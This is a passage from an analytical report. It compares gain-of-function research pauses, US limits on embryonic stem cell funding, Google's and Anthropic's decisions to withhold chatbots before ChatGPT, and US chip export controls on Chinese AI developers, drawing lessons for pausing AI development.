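Critics argue that the recent pauses leave countries less prepared for epidemics. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, arguing that the suspensions were delaying treatments and diagnostic tests and making the United States more vulnerable (ASM 2025). Experts raised similar fears about the 2026 policy in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The epidemiologist Ian Lipkin and the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff have argued that gain-of-function research is essential for detecting, preventing and treating diseases that could cause pandemics.

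Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned for strict limits, replies that their article confuses ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind. In *Headwinds and harm* (2026), he challenges defenders to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that the dangerous kind helped to produce. He considers the 2024 rules weak and the 2026 rules excellent. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that others thought the 2024 rules had been weakened, because the final version was narrower than an earlier proposal.

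Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, has long wanted tighter control, but his support for particular measures has depended on their details. He welcomed the 2014 pause as "really excellent news" in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. He gave the 2024 rules an A minus but regretted how little the public would learn about the approved research (Zimmer and Mueller (2024)). He cautiously supported the 2025 order. He thinks the 2026 policy could be too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how officials apply it, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

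The two sides are partly talking about different projects. The suspended tuberculosis grants included basic research on a disease that people already have, while Wain-Hobson is mainly worried about viruses that would exist only if someone made them. One side will therefore see a pause that covers both as harmful, and the other will see it as necessary. Neither side has much direct evidence, since critics can't easily identify a treatment that a pause prevented and supporters can't identify an outbreak that one averted.

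### Which safety rules lasted

The first of these pauses left the most durable safety rules. The four containment levels survive as biosafety levels 1 to 4, which laboratories around the world use. Institutions with NIH money still have biosafety committees that review experiments. NIH could relax or tighten its guidelines as it learned more, without stopping the research again. In 1980 the Cambridge city council revived its residents' safety board, dormant since 1977, to examine commercial manufacturing (McKibben (1980), in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

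The later pauses produced rules that were easier to discard. In 2012 and 2013 the government introduced reviews of research that could be misused, and a special review for H5N1 projects. During the next pause it paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to compare the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. In a 2016 report of about 1,000 pages, Gryphon concluded that most such experiments added little to the risk of working with natural viruses, but that a small number could make a pandemic more likely or more severe. A framework published in 2017 therefore sent only the most worrying proposals to a special panel, and only a handful reached it. In 2024 the government issued rules to replace this system, but the 2025 order called for their replacement just as they were about to take effect. The 2026 policy now supersedes those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

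Wain-Hobson points out that most of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy had already appeared in a 2004 report. But officials had to argue again about which organisms to cover, who should review proposals and how much risk to accept. In 2025 NIH again paused a broad list of projects and reviewed them afterwards, nine years after Gryphon had tried to identify the few that mattered most.

One reason for the difference is what each pause produced. Asilomar led to practical containment instructions that laboratories followed every day, so people gained experience with them and could see when they were too strict. The later pauses mainly produced procedures for deciding whether an experiment should take place. A new administration can rewrite such procedures without losing much practical skill, and people still disagree about the underlying question. Laboratories probably lost little containment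 know-how during the 2014 pause, since they could keep working with natural viruses in the same high-containment rooms. But the pause did not directly address accidents like the anthrax exposures that had helped bring it about, which came from ordinary mishandling of a dangerous organism rather than from making one more dangerous.

NIH now plans to replace the nearly 50-year-old guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would keep the local biosafety committees and extend the rules from modified organisms to all biological hazards in medical research laboratories at NIH-supported institutions. NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026) also mentions a standard form for reporting incidents and accidents. Gryphon found in 2016 that good data on human error in laboratories were scarce.

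## American limits on embryonic stem cell funding, 2001 to 2010

Several teams have measured what foreign laboratories gained from 2001 to 2009, when the American government funded only some research on human embryonic stem cells. American laboratories fell behind in the first years, then mostly caught up before the restriction ended. Nobody seems to have measured foreign gains during the period when the United States withheld money from research on dangerous pathogens.

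Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998. A laboratory can keep the cells dividing for years as a "line" and share them with other laboratories. Starting a new line destroys an embryo, so many people object to the research.

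### What the 2001 rule allowed

According to *International Stem Cell Collaboration*, Congress has added the Dickey-Wicker amendment to each year's health budget since 1995, banning federal money for research that destroys embryos. Thomson had relied on a biotechnology company, Geron. Under President Clinton, NIH concluded that it could fund work on stem cell lines that others had created without federal money, and it invited proposals in August 2000. The next administration put the proposals on hold.

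On 9 August 2001 President Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. States, companies and donors could still fund both. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) point out in *Growing Stem Cells* that the policy gave the field its first clear route to federal money, so it was a restriction only relative to what scientists had expected. NIH approved 78 lines, but only 21 proved fit for research, and most of the early lines had been grown on mouse cells, which made them poorly suited to treating patients.

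A scientist who used both federal money and unapproved stem cell lines had to run two physically separate laboratories. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his effort in the field because the work took time and resources from other things, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

In 2006 and 2007, Congress passed bills to lift the restriction, and Bush vetoed both. President Obama lifted it in March 2009, and NIH approved the first new lines that December. The Dickey-Wicker amendment remained in force, so federal money still could not pay for creating a line.

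### How far American research fell

The American share of world science was already shrinking, so a fall in the country's share of stem cell papers would be weak evidence that the funding limits had an effect. Furman and his co-authors therefore compared stem cell research with research on RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching genes off. American scientists had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, and the limits did not apply to RNAi. The researchers took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from an NIH report of June 2001 and counted the later papers that cited them, up to 2007, separating those with an American corresponding author from the rest. They did the same for 51 papers on RNAi.

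If American papers lost ground to foreign ones in stem cells but not in RNAi, the difference is an estimate of the policy's effect. In the table, 1 means American stem cell research kept pace with foreign research after allowing for the trend in RNAi, and 0.5 means it produced half as much as it would have if it had kept pace.

| Year | American output relative to foreign output |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.64 |
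| 2000 | 0.89 |
| 2001 | 0.49 |
| 2002 | 0.43 |
| 2003 | 0.40 |
| 2004 | 0.67 |
| 2005 | 0.74 |
| 2006 | 0.66 |
| 2007 | 0.79 |

American output averaged 59% below the expected level in 2002–2003 and 29% below it in 2004–2007. A comparison with neighbouring papers in the same journals gave a similar pattern.

American laboratories had probably recovered most of their position by 2007, but the data are too imprecise to show that they had recovered all of it. The margin of error for that year runs from about half the expected output to a fifth more than expected. Furman and colleagues are somewhat generous in describing a steady rebound that had closed the gap, statistically speaking, by 2007, since most of the improvement came in one jump between 2003 and 2004.

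The August announcement could not have caused much of the 2001 decline, because a paper usually appears six months to a year after the work begins. Furman and colleagues attribute the decline to uncertainty after the 2000 election. The 1999 estimate was low even though there were no restrictions yet, which shows how noisy the yearly estimates are.

Output at the 25 leading American universities fell by about a third on average, mostly in 2002 and 2003, and then returned almost to normal. Output at other American institutions fell by 46% and had only partly recovered by 2007. A national average can therefore hide a lasting loss at institutions without rich donors.

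All these figures measure yearly output, so a return to the normal rate does not replace papers that nobody wrote in 2002. But the field was small then. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, counted 31 experimental papers worldwide in 2003 and nearly 430 in 2011. The missing early work would have been a small part of what scientists knew a few years later, and Americans could read what others had published in the meantime.

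### Why some studies found no decline

The first warning that the United States was behind came in *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006), which found 132 papers up to the end of 2004 that had used or created human embryonic stem cells. After 2002, American output was well below that of other countries combined, and Owen-Smith and McCormick expected the gap to grow if the trends continued. They also found reasons to think it could be closed. Of the 74 institutions that published their first such paper in 2003 or 2004, 32 were American, so new American groups were still entering the field.

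Levine (2008) also judged that the United States was underperforming in human embryonic stem cell research. American scientists had published 36% of papers in the field, compared with 46% in molecular biology and 47% on RNAi, according to a summary in the Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research*.

Löser and colleagues reject the idea of a decline. By their count, Americans produced 41.2% of the world's experimental papers in 2002–2006 and 41.6% in 2007–2011. They also object to the comparison with RNAi, because any competent molecular biology laboratory could take up that technique, whereas embryonic stem cells were scarce and hard to keep alive. This criticism is fair, but an easy technique also spreads quickly abroad, so the difference could bias the comparison in either direction. A constant share also doesn't show what the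 share would have been without the rule.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Moon and Cho (2014) explain in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* that American performance seems to decline when measured by papers that cite Thomson's discovery, but to hold up when measured by papers that create or use the cells. Both results could be right, since laboratories that already worked with the cells may have carried on while others that would have built on the discovery chose different subjects.

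Moon and Cho also looked at the creation of new lines, the work that the rule discouraged most. The American share of those papers fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, then rose to 27% in 2006–2008. Federal money could not have paid for this work even without the rule, but the rule made new lines less useful because nobody could study them with federal money either. The numbers are very small, with only five American papers in 2002–2005. In the same years, the American share of all papers on human embryonic stem cells rose from 22% to 31%.

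The largest of these studies supports the conclusion of Löser's team about the decade as a whole. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States between 2001 and 2010*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) examined 1,847 publications and found an American share of 34%, the same as in RNAi and slightly higher than in other stem cell research. They too report a brief early lag, and Löser's team accepts that the rule may have delayed some work after 2001. So the critics mainly dispute how large the lag was and whether any of it lasted.

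### Private money, foreign partners and a new kind of cell

Universities with wealthy donors were the first that could replace federal money. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after the rule.

State money arrived too late to explain the jump in output in 2004. Californians approved Proposition 71, which committed $3 billion to stem cell research, in November 2004, but lawsuits held up the programme. No state handed out grants until New Jersey did in December 2005, and even in 2007 laboratories had received only a small part of the money the states had promised.

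State funding probably explains where the research went afterwards. States provided $250 million in 2007, while NIH spent $88 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2008. Vakili and colleagues found that output in the states that had funded the research early pulled sharply ahead from about 2007, while output fell in states that never funded it. California alone accounted for 30% of American publications.

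*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the rule had increased funding by provoking states, companies and donors to act. That may be true of total funding, but Furman and colleagues warn that other sources may be able to replace federal money only for a few institutions and in fields as small as this one.

American scientists could also work with colleagues in countries that had looser rules. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards. Between 1998 and 2008, 70% of American papers on creating new stem cell lines had a foreign co-author, against 23% of American papers on RNAi, according to Moon and Cho. Partnership was a large part of the recovery in the most restricted work, as 20 of the 30 American papers on new lines in 2006–2008 had foreign co-authors. Rival companies have much less reason to help each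 other.

The last way around the rule was a new method of making stem cells. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells. The next year his group and Thomson's did the same with human cells. These induced stem cells required no embryo, so the rule did not apply to them. A new method like this can let a follower overtake the leader, as some models of patent races predict, but the United States was already strong in the new field. By Löser's count, it produced 67% of the world's papers on human induced stem cells in 2008 and 49% in 2011.

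Induced cells came too late to cause the recovery of 2004, and they did not quickly replace embryonic stem cells. About three-quarters of the early papers on induced cells also used embryonic ones, often to check that the new cells behaved as they should. *Mapping the translational science policy ‘valley of death’* says that such advances arguably came despite the funding restriction rather than because of it.

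### A limit on funding

These responses were all possible because the rule restricted federal money but left the research legal. Some other countries went further. Vakili's team classed ten countries as constrained, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy. Most of them banned at least some research on human embryonic stem cells while allowing work on other stem cells. The ten countries together produced 28% of the world's papers on other stem cells from 1999 to 2010, but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells.

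This gap did not close while the restrictions lasted. The comparison is rough because it gives each country one label for the whole period, even though some changed their laws. Still, these countries may be a better guide to AI than the United States, because a company that stops a training run can't ask a donor or a foreign partner to continue it.

The American rule also seems to have encouraged rivals. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in which people working on regenerative medicine in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance had given their countries a chance to make a difference. If rivals invest more because the leader holds back, the gap can grow for longer than it would from the restriction alone. In this case, the United States remained far ahead of any other single country, with Britain second at 8% of publications.

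The case offers almost no evidence about safety know-how. Bush objected to the destruction of embryos, not to anything the cells might do, so scientists had no hazard to contain and could not remove his objection through research. A developer that pauses for safety can hope to fix the fault it has found, whereas this restriction ended because a new president took a different view.

### The injunction of 2010

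The field faced a second disruption in late August 2010, about 17 months after Obama lifted the rule, when federal judge Royce Lamberth ordered NIH to stop funding research on embryonic stem cells while a lawsuit continued. Two scientists who worked with adult stem cells had sued, arguing that the funding broke the Dickey-Wicker amendment. The government warned that NIH would have to shut down eight of its own projects, worth $9.5 million and involving 45 scientists, according to Courthouse News. An appeals court suspended the order in early September.

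That court overturned the order in April 2011 by two votes to one. Greely (2011) noted in *A Good Day for Embryonic Stem Cell Research* that the decision had no immediate effect because funding had already resumed. In August 2012 the court ruled again that NIH could fund the research.

Funding stopped for less than three weeks, but the uncertainty lasted much longer. Levine surveyed 370 American stem cell scientists in November 2010, after funding had restarted, for *Policy uncertainty and the conduct of stem cell research* (2011). According to California Healthline's *Survey*, 50 were delaying plans for embryonic stem cell research, 34 were moving away from it, and 44 said the uncertainty was impeding their work. Some scientists who did not use embryonic cells also reported effects.

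It is harder to tell whether these intentions reduced output. *The race is on*, by DeRouen and colleagues, reports that American publication slowed between 2008 and 2010 and declined in the final year, but most papers from 2010 must have been under way before the injunction. Löser's team disputes that decline and puts the American share at 40.7% in 2011, very close to its average for the previous four years, though even 2011 is early for a full effect to appear.

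If the second shock did less damage, the most obvious reason is that it was short. Laboratories were also better prepared than in 2001. By 2010 several states had working grant programmes, some universities had private money and separate laboratories, and many scientists could use induced cells instead.

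## Chatbots that Google and Anthropic withheld, 2021 to 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google and Anthropic already had chatbots and had chosen not to release them. Both companies kept training and studying their models, whereas most of the restrictions in other technologies stopped research or production. Both released a chatbot within four months of ChatGPT, so there are several years of results to compare.

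### Google's repeated refusals

Google's first candidate was the chatbot Meena. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) reported that its replies averaged 79% for sensibleness and specificity, compared with 86% for people. They added that Google would not offer an external demo for the time being because of safety and bias challenges.

The team had wanted at least a limited release of Meena, but according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Two of the researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, kept pressing. They asked Google to give outside researchers access, tried to build the chatbot into the company's voice assistant, and later asked for a public demonstration. In May 2021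 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed an audience two prerecorded conversations with Meena's successor, LaMDA, but the company still did not release it.

Google again considered a release for May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed that LaMDA was sentient, says the company dropped the idea when his claims caused controversy among staff. That August, Google let people try LaMDA in a few structured scenarios through an app, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*.

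Google kept training models while it withheld its chatbots. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), about 50 times as many as Meena. Google trained it on nearly 40 times as many words, using 1,024 of its own chips for almost 58 days.

For more than two years, Google repeatedly refused to release a chatbot, but it lost no users to competitors because none had a comparable product on the market. It began to fall behind within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

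### Caution and commercial doubt

Google had strong commercial reasons to be careful. Search advertising brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, and executives worried that a chatbot's mistakes would damage the company's reputation. In December 2022, Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told staff that such mistakes could make users trust its other products less, as Gizmodo reported. In early 2023, a factual error in a demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard wiped $100 billion off the company's market value, according to Fortune (2023). Because a safety failure would also have hurt Google commercially, we cannot tell from its leaders' stated reasons whether safety or business worried them more.

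After ChatGPT's release, Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022 and accepted more risk, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, suggested to her reviewers that a product might launch with a fairness score of 80 or 85% instead of 99%. In March 2023 she overruled a risk evaluation that had found Bard unready, according to people familiar with the matter. Gennai says she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who decided on a limited launch with extra safeguards.

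Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, the model Google had been refusing to release. The model had probably not become much safer in four months, but delaying a release now posed a much greater risk to Google's business. The risk to Google's reputation may also have fallen, because ChatGPT had made the public used to chatbots that make things up. According to NDTV, Pichai has since said that before ChatGPT, Google's chatbot was not good enough for people to have "been okay with Google putting out that product". Google's caution seems to have been genuine, but it ended when the company faced a serious competitor.

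Anthropic was about a year old and had roughly 50 staff when it faced the same choice. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the company also held Claude back because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. He put the delay at roughly six months, but Claude came out in March 2023, closer to a year after the spring of 2022.

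Amodei's explanation is easier to believe than Google's, since Anthropic was a young company with no search business to protect and much to gain from a popular product. Its decision to end the delay is harder to interpret. ChatGPT had already started the race, which removed Amodei's main reason for waiting. But Anthropic probably also needed new investors after FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested $500 million in it, went bankrupt in November 2022.

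Amodei thinks the world "probably" gained a few months from the decision, according to NDTV. That gain is uncertain because OpenAI launched ChatGPT on its own schedule. Google and Anthropic had no agreement with each other or with OpenAI, and ChatGPT's release was enough to end both companies' restrictions.

### The users they lost

By April 2023 ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users, and Bard was still not as widely available, Fortune reported. In October 2025 OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Google's parent company reported 650 million monthly users for Gemini, formerly Bard. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, so the gap was larger than those figures suggest. Despite owning the most widely used search engine and phone software, Google had narrowed the gap but not closed it after nearly three years.

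NDTV reported that Amodei told a podcast the delay was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI because of it. Perrigo estimates that the delay probably cost billions of dollars. Both may overstate what Anthropic could have gained, because a company of 50 people might have struggled to serve even a fraction of ChatGPT's users.

Comparable figures for Claude's users are scarce, so revenue is a better measure. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at roughly $10 billion after three years of tenfold growth, which implies about $1 billion a year earlier and $100 million the year before that. The table compares these figures with those that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published in January 2026.

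| End of year | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI's revenue as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $0.1 billion | $2 billion | 20 |
| 2024 | about $1 billion | $6 billion | 6 |
| 2025 | about $10 billion | over $20 billion | 2 |

The gap shrank quickly as a ratio but grew in absolute terms, from about $2 billion to about $10 billion. The absolute gap matters because developers pay for chips in dollars. But investors were paying for growth, and by February 2026 they valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

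Anthropic earned much of this money from businesses, particularly those that use Claude to write software. A business can test two models on its own work and switch to the better one, whereas many consumers keep using the first chatbot they tried. OpenAI's early lead with ChatGPT therefore helped it more with consumers than with businesses. Fortune described Anthropic as a leading rival to OpenAI and Google, although Claude was still less well known than ChatGPT.

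### How they caught up in capability

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out in March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT and two years after Bard opened to the public. Gemini 3 Pro set another record in November 2025. Anthropic took less time, by a looser standard. Perrigo writes that Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable public system when it was released in March 2024, 16 months after ChatGPT.

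The withheld release explains only part of Google's 28-month lag. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its next major model, in August 2022, before ChatGPT had any users, so income and feedback from ChatGPT could not have paid for GPT-4 or shaped its pretraining. OpenAI had got ahead through its research while Google was free to train any model it wanted.

Still, the policy hurt Google's research in two ways. First, Google lost people who knew how to build such models. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021, frustrated that they could not get LaMDA to the public, although Pichai personally asked them to stay. Their new company, Character, released its own chatbots the following year. Second, the ban on releases became, in part, a restriction on internal use. A former employee told reporters that before the code red, many Google engineers could hardly get access to the company's most advanced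 models. Some began by experimenting with other companies' models instead.

Google had the resources to repair this damage. Pichai later invested heavily in AI and brought the company's cofounders back to help, according to Business Insider. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories. In August 2024 it rehired De Freitas and Shazeer through a licensing deal with Character, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, and Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini. Few developers could afford such a deal.

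Anthropic relied on outside money and on the experience of its founders, several of whom had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. By 2024 it had raised more than $7 billion from investors including Amazon and Google. ChatGPT probably made this easier, because it set off a rush of investment in AI and Anthropic had a comparable model. Training was also cheaper then. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3 at between $30 million and $300 million, and predicted about $1 billion for frontier models trained in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion for the generation after that. A company catching up at those later prices would depend far more on its investors' patience.

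No capability gap from 2022 remained by April 2026, when Anthropic withheld another model, Mythos Preview. The carry-over factor between these two restrictions was therefore close to zero for capability, but not for the number of consumer users. The four-year interval between them was unusually long, so the result provides little evidence about developers that pause every few months.

### What they learned about safety

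The LaMDA paper contains the best evidence of what Google learned during its years of waiting. Thoppilan and colleagues paid people to hold 8,000 conversations with the model, some natural, some on sensitive topics, and some meant to provoke it into breaking Google's safety rules. Other workers marked which replies broke the rules. The researchers used those labels to train LaMDA to detect unsafe replies, so that it could generate several answers and discard the unsafe ones before choosing. Making the model larger did little by itself to make it safer, but this extra training helped at every size and needed very little data. Google published the method, so other developers could learn from it.

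But most of the testers found only common problems, and according to the paper, rare ones could have severe consequences. One of Bard's internal testers later wrote that the chatbot regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. When Google opened Bard to the public, it wrote in *Try Bard and share your feedback* that "the next critical step" was to hear from more people.

Anthropic's clearest research result from this period is Constitutional AI, a training method it published in December 2022, before releasing Claude. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit a written set of principles, and is then trained to favour the better answers. The company still uses the method and argues that it works only on large models. If so, developing it required Anthropic to train Claude but not to release it. Nobody can show that the delay led to the method, although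 a team of 50 without millions of customers to support presumably had more time for research.

A developer can learn things from a release that its own staff would not find. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people use it. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, and it used customers' requests to train InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method ChatGPT largely followed. Google and Anthropic still had full access to their own models, but by withholding their chatbots they gave up what they could have learned from users. Those lessons were mostly about what a chatbot should refuse to say, and they have limited use for containing a model that can act on its own.

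Know-how also helps only if a company acts on it. Google had held back a product for years on safety grounds, but it relaxed its standards within weeks of falling behind, and the people who reviewed products for harm lost influence. They told reporters that managers had instructed them not to get in the way of new AI products, and their team lost at least three members in the January 2023 layoffs, including the head of governance. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority, and some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But the reviewers' complaints fit the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which teams skimp on safety.

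## Chinese AI developers under successive American chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has limited which chips Chinese AI developers can buy, and it has tightened the limits several times. Unlike a pause, these controls were imposed by a foreign government, limit only one input, and leave Chinese developers free to train, test and release models. Because those developers keep practising, they have no reason to forget what they know. The controls also stay in force between rounds, whereas a developer that pauses can work at full speed afterwards. If the effects of repeated restriction compound within AI, Chinese developers should fall further behind with each round.

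### The rounds of controls

The Commerce Department set out most of these measures in public notices, but it restricted the H20 chip in a letter to Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. Nvidia then told its investors about the restriction.

| Date | New restriction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The fastest AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and tools for making advanced chips | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips |
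| October 2023 | The A800, the H800 and other chips, under new limits on processing power | Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | The fast memory that AI chips need, more chipmaking tools, and trade with 140 more companies | Chinese companies had already stocked up on memory |
| January 2025 | Advanced chips for most of the world, to stop them reaching China through other countries | The department announced in May that it would withdraw the rule |
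| April 2025 | The H20 | The government agreed in July to allow sales, and later asked for 15% of the revenue |
| September 2025 | Exports to firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies | The department suspended the rule in November for a year |
| January 2026 | None | The department began to consider licences for the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, case by case |

Only the first three rounds of controls lasted. The US government withdrew, reversed or suspended each of the next three within months, so the pressure on Chinese developers did not rise steadily.

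### Whether the lag grew

From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch calculated it for each day as the time since the leading American model last scored no more than one point above that day's best Chinese model.

The table below shows how the lag changed when measured more simply, as the time since an American model first scored higher than the best Chinese one. The scores come from that page and from Epoch AI's May 2026 data on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

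| Date | Best Chinese score | First American model above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 117 (Yi-34B) | GPT-4, March 2023 | 8 months |
| May 2024 | still below GPT-4's 126 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 months |
| July 2025 | 146 (Qwen3) | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |
| December 2025 | 146 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | o3, April 2025 | 7 to 8 months |
| April 2026 | 152 (Kimi K2.6) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |

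The lag grew from about eight months to 14 after the October 2023 round. But GPT-4 was hard for everyone to match, and even Anthropic, whose chip purchases were not restricted, took about a year. The next round, in December 2024, came seven weeks before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, too late to affect R1's training. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, the gap on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven months since then.

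The lag grew again after the H20 restriction of April 2025. The best Chinese score rose by less than a point between July and December, while the American record went from 147 to about 154. Chinese developers then gained five points in under five months. The H20 restriction may have helped slow Chinese progress in the autumn, since a chip shortage takes months to affect finished models. However, the American government had agreed by July to let sales resume, and the H20 is better suited to running models than to training them.

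The lag grew after two of the rounds and then shrank. It peaked at 14 months the first time and at seven or eight the second, whereas a carry-over factor above 1 should have made each peak higher than the last. The gap in index points hardly changed over the last year of data. OpenAI's o3 was about seven points ahead of the best Chinese models in April 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro was about eight points ahead a year later. Scores have margins of error of several points, so the one-point difference is not evidence that the gap grew.

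By contrast, Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models, the best of which are now nearly all Chinese, have fallen slightly further behind closed ones. An earlier Epoch AI comparison found that they lagged the best closed models by an average of three months and about seven index points up to October 2025. Since January 2026 the average has been four months and eight points, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. But the four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up if it is not clearly worse than the closed one. If it has to score strictly higher, the lag becomes six months, so the choice of rule changes the lag by more than the reported widening.

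### How the choice of tests changes the answer

In May 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the lag was about two months. CAISI had committed to its own tests in advance, and DeepSeek could not have trained for the ones that were private. CAISI combined the results using a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. By this method, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

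Different testers have also reached different answers about a single model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026:

| Test | Model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all tasks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

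The first figure comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), and the CAISI results come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). They disagree partly because the best models score close to the maximum on some tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 42% and 78%. Averaging over many easy tests makes the two models look close. Interconnects objects that a few tests, including PortBench, weigh heavily in CAISI's result, and that CAISI ran coding tasks with simple tools rather than the software that models train with.

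In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI measured only cyber skills and warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. It also said the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps at the frontier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months. The gap may have widened again, but Epoch used different tests.

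Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how quickly people can draw conclusions that testing has not yet supported. When it appeared in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, by Moonshot's own figures, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests. A week after the release, the British and American institutes tested K3's cyber skills. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, K3 never gained full control of a target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times.

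All these comparisons may understate the lag because American developers don't release everything they build. Epoch AI notes that its index omits models without enough public results. CAISI did test Anthropic's withheld Mythos Preview, which scored 80% on PortBench, almost twice GLM-5.2's score.

### What kept Chinese developers close

Chinese companies bought large numbers of chips while they still could. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, on 2,048 H800s, which the first round of controls allowed and the second banned. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought another 10,000 to several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024. Because that range is so wide, it is hard to say how severe the controls were in practice.

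Scarcity also gave developers a reason to use their chips efficiently. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with a little over a quarter of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4, yet Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher. GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing power as Kimi K2.5 and scores two points more, although Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's computing power speculative. Efficiency alone can't close a gap, because American developers can adopt the same methods and run them on more chips.

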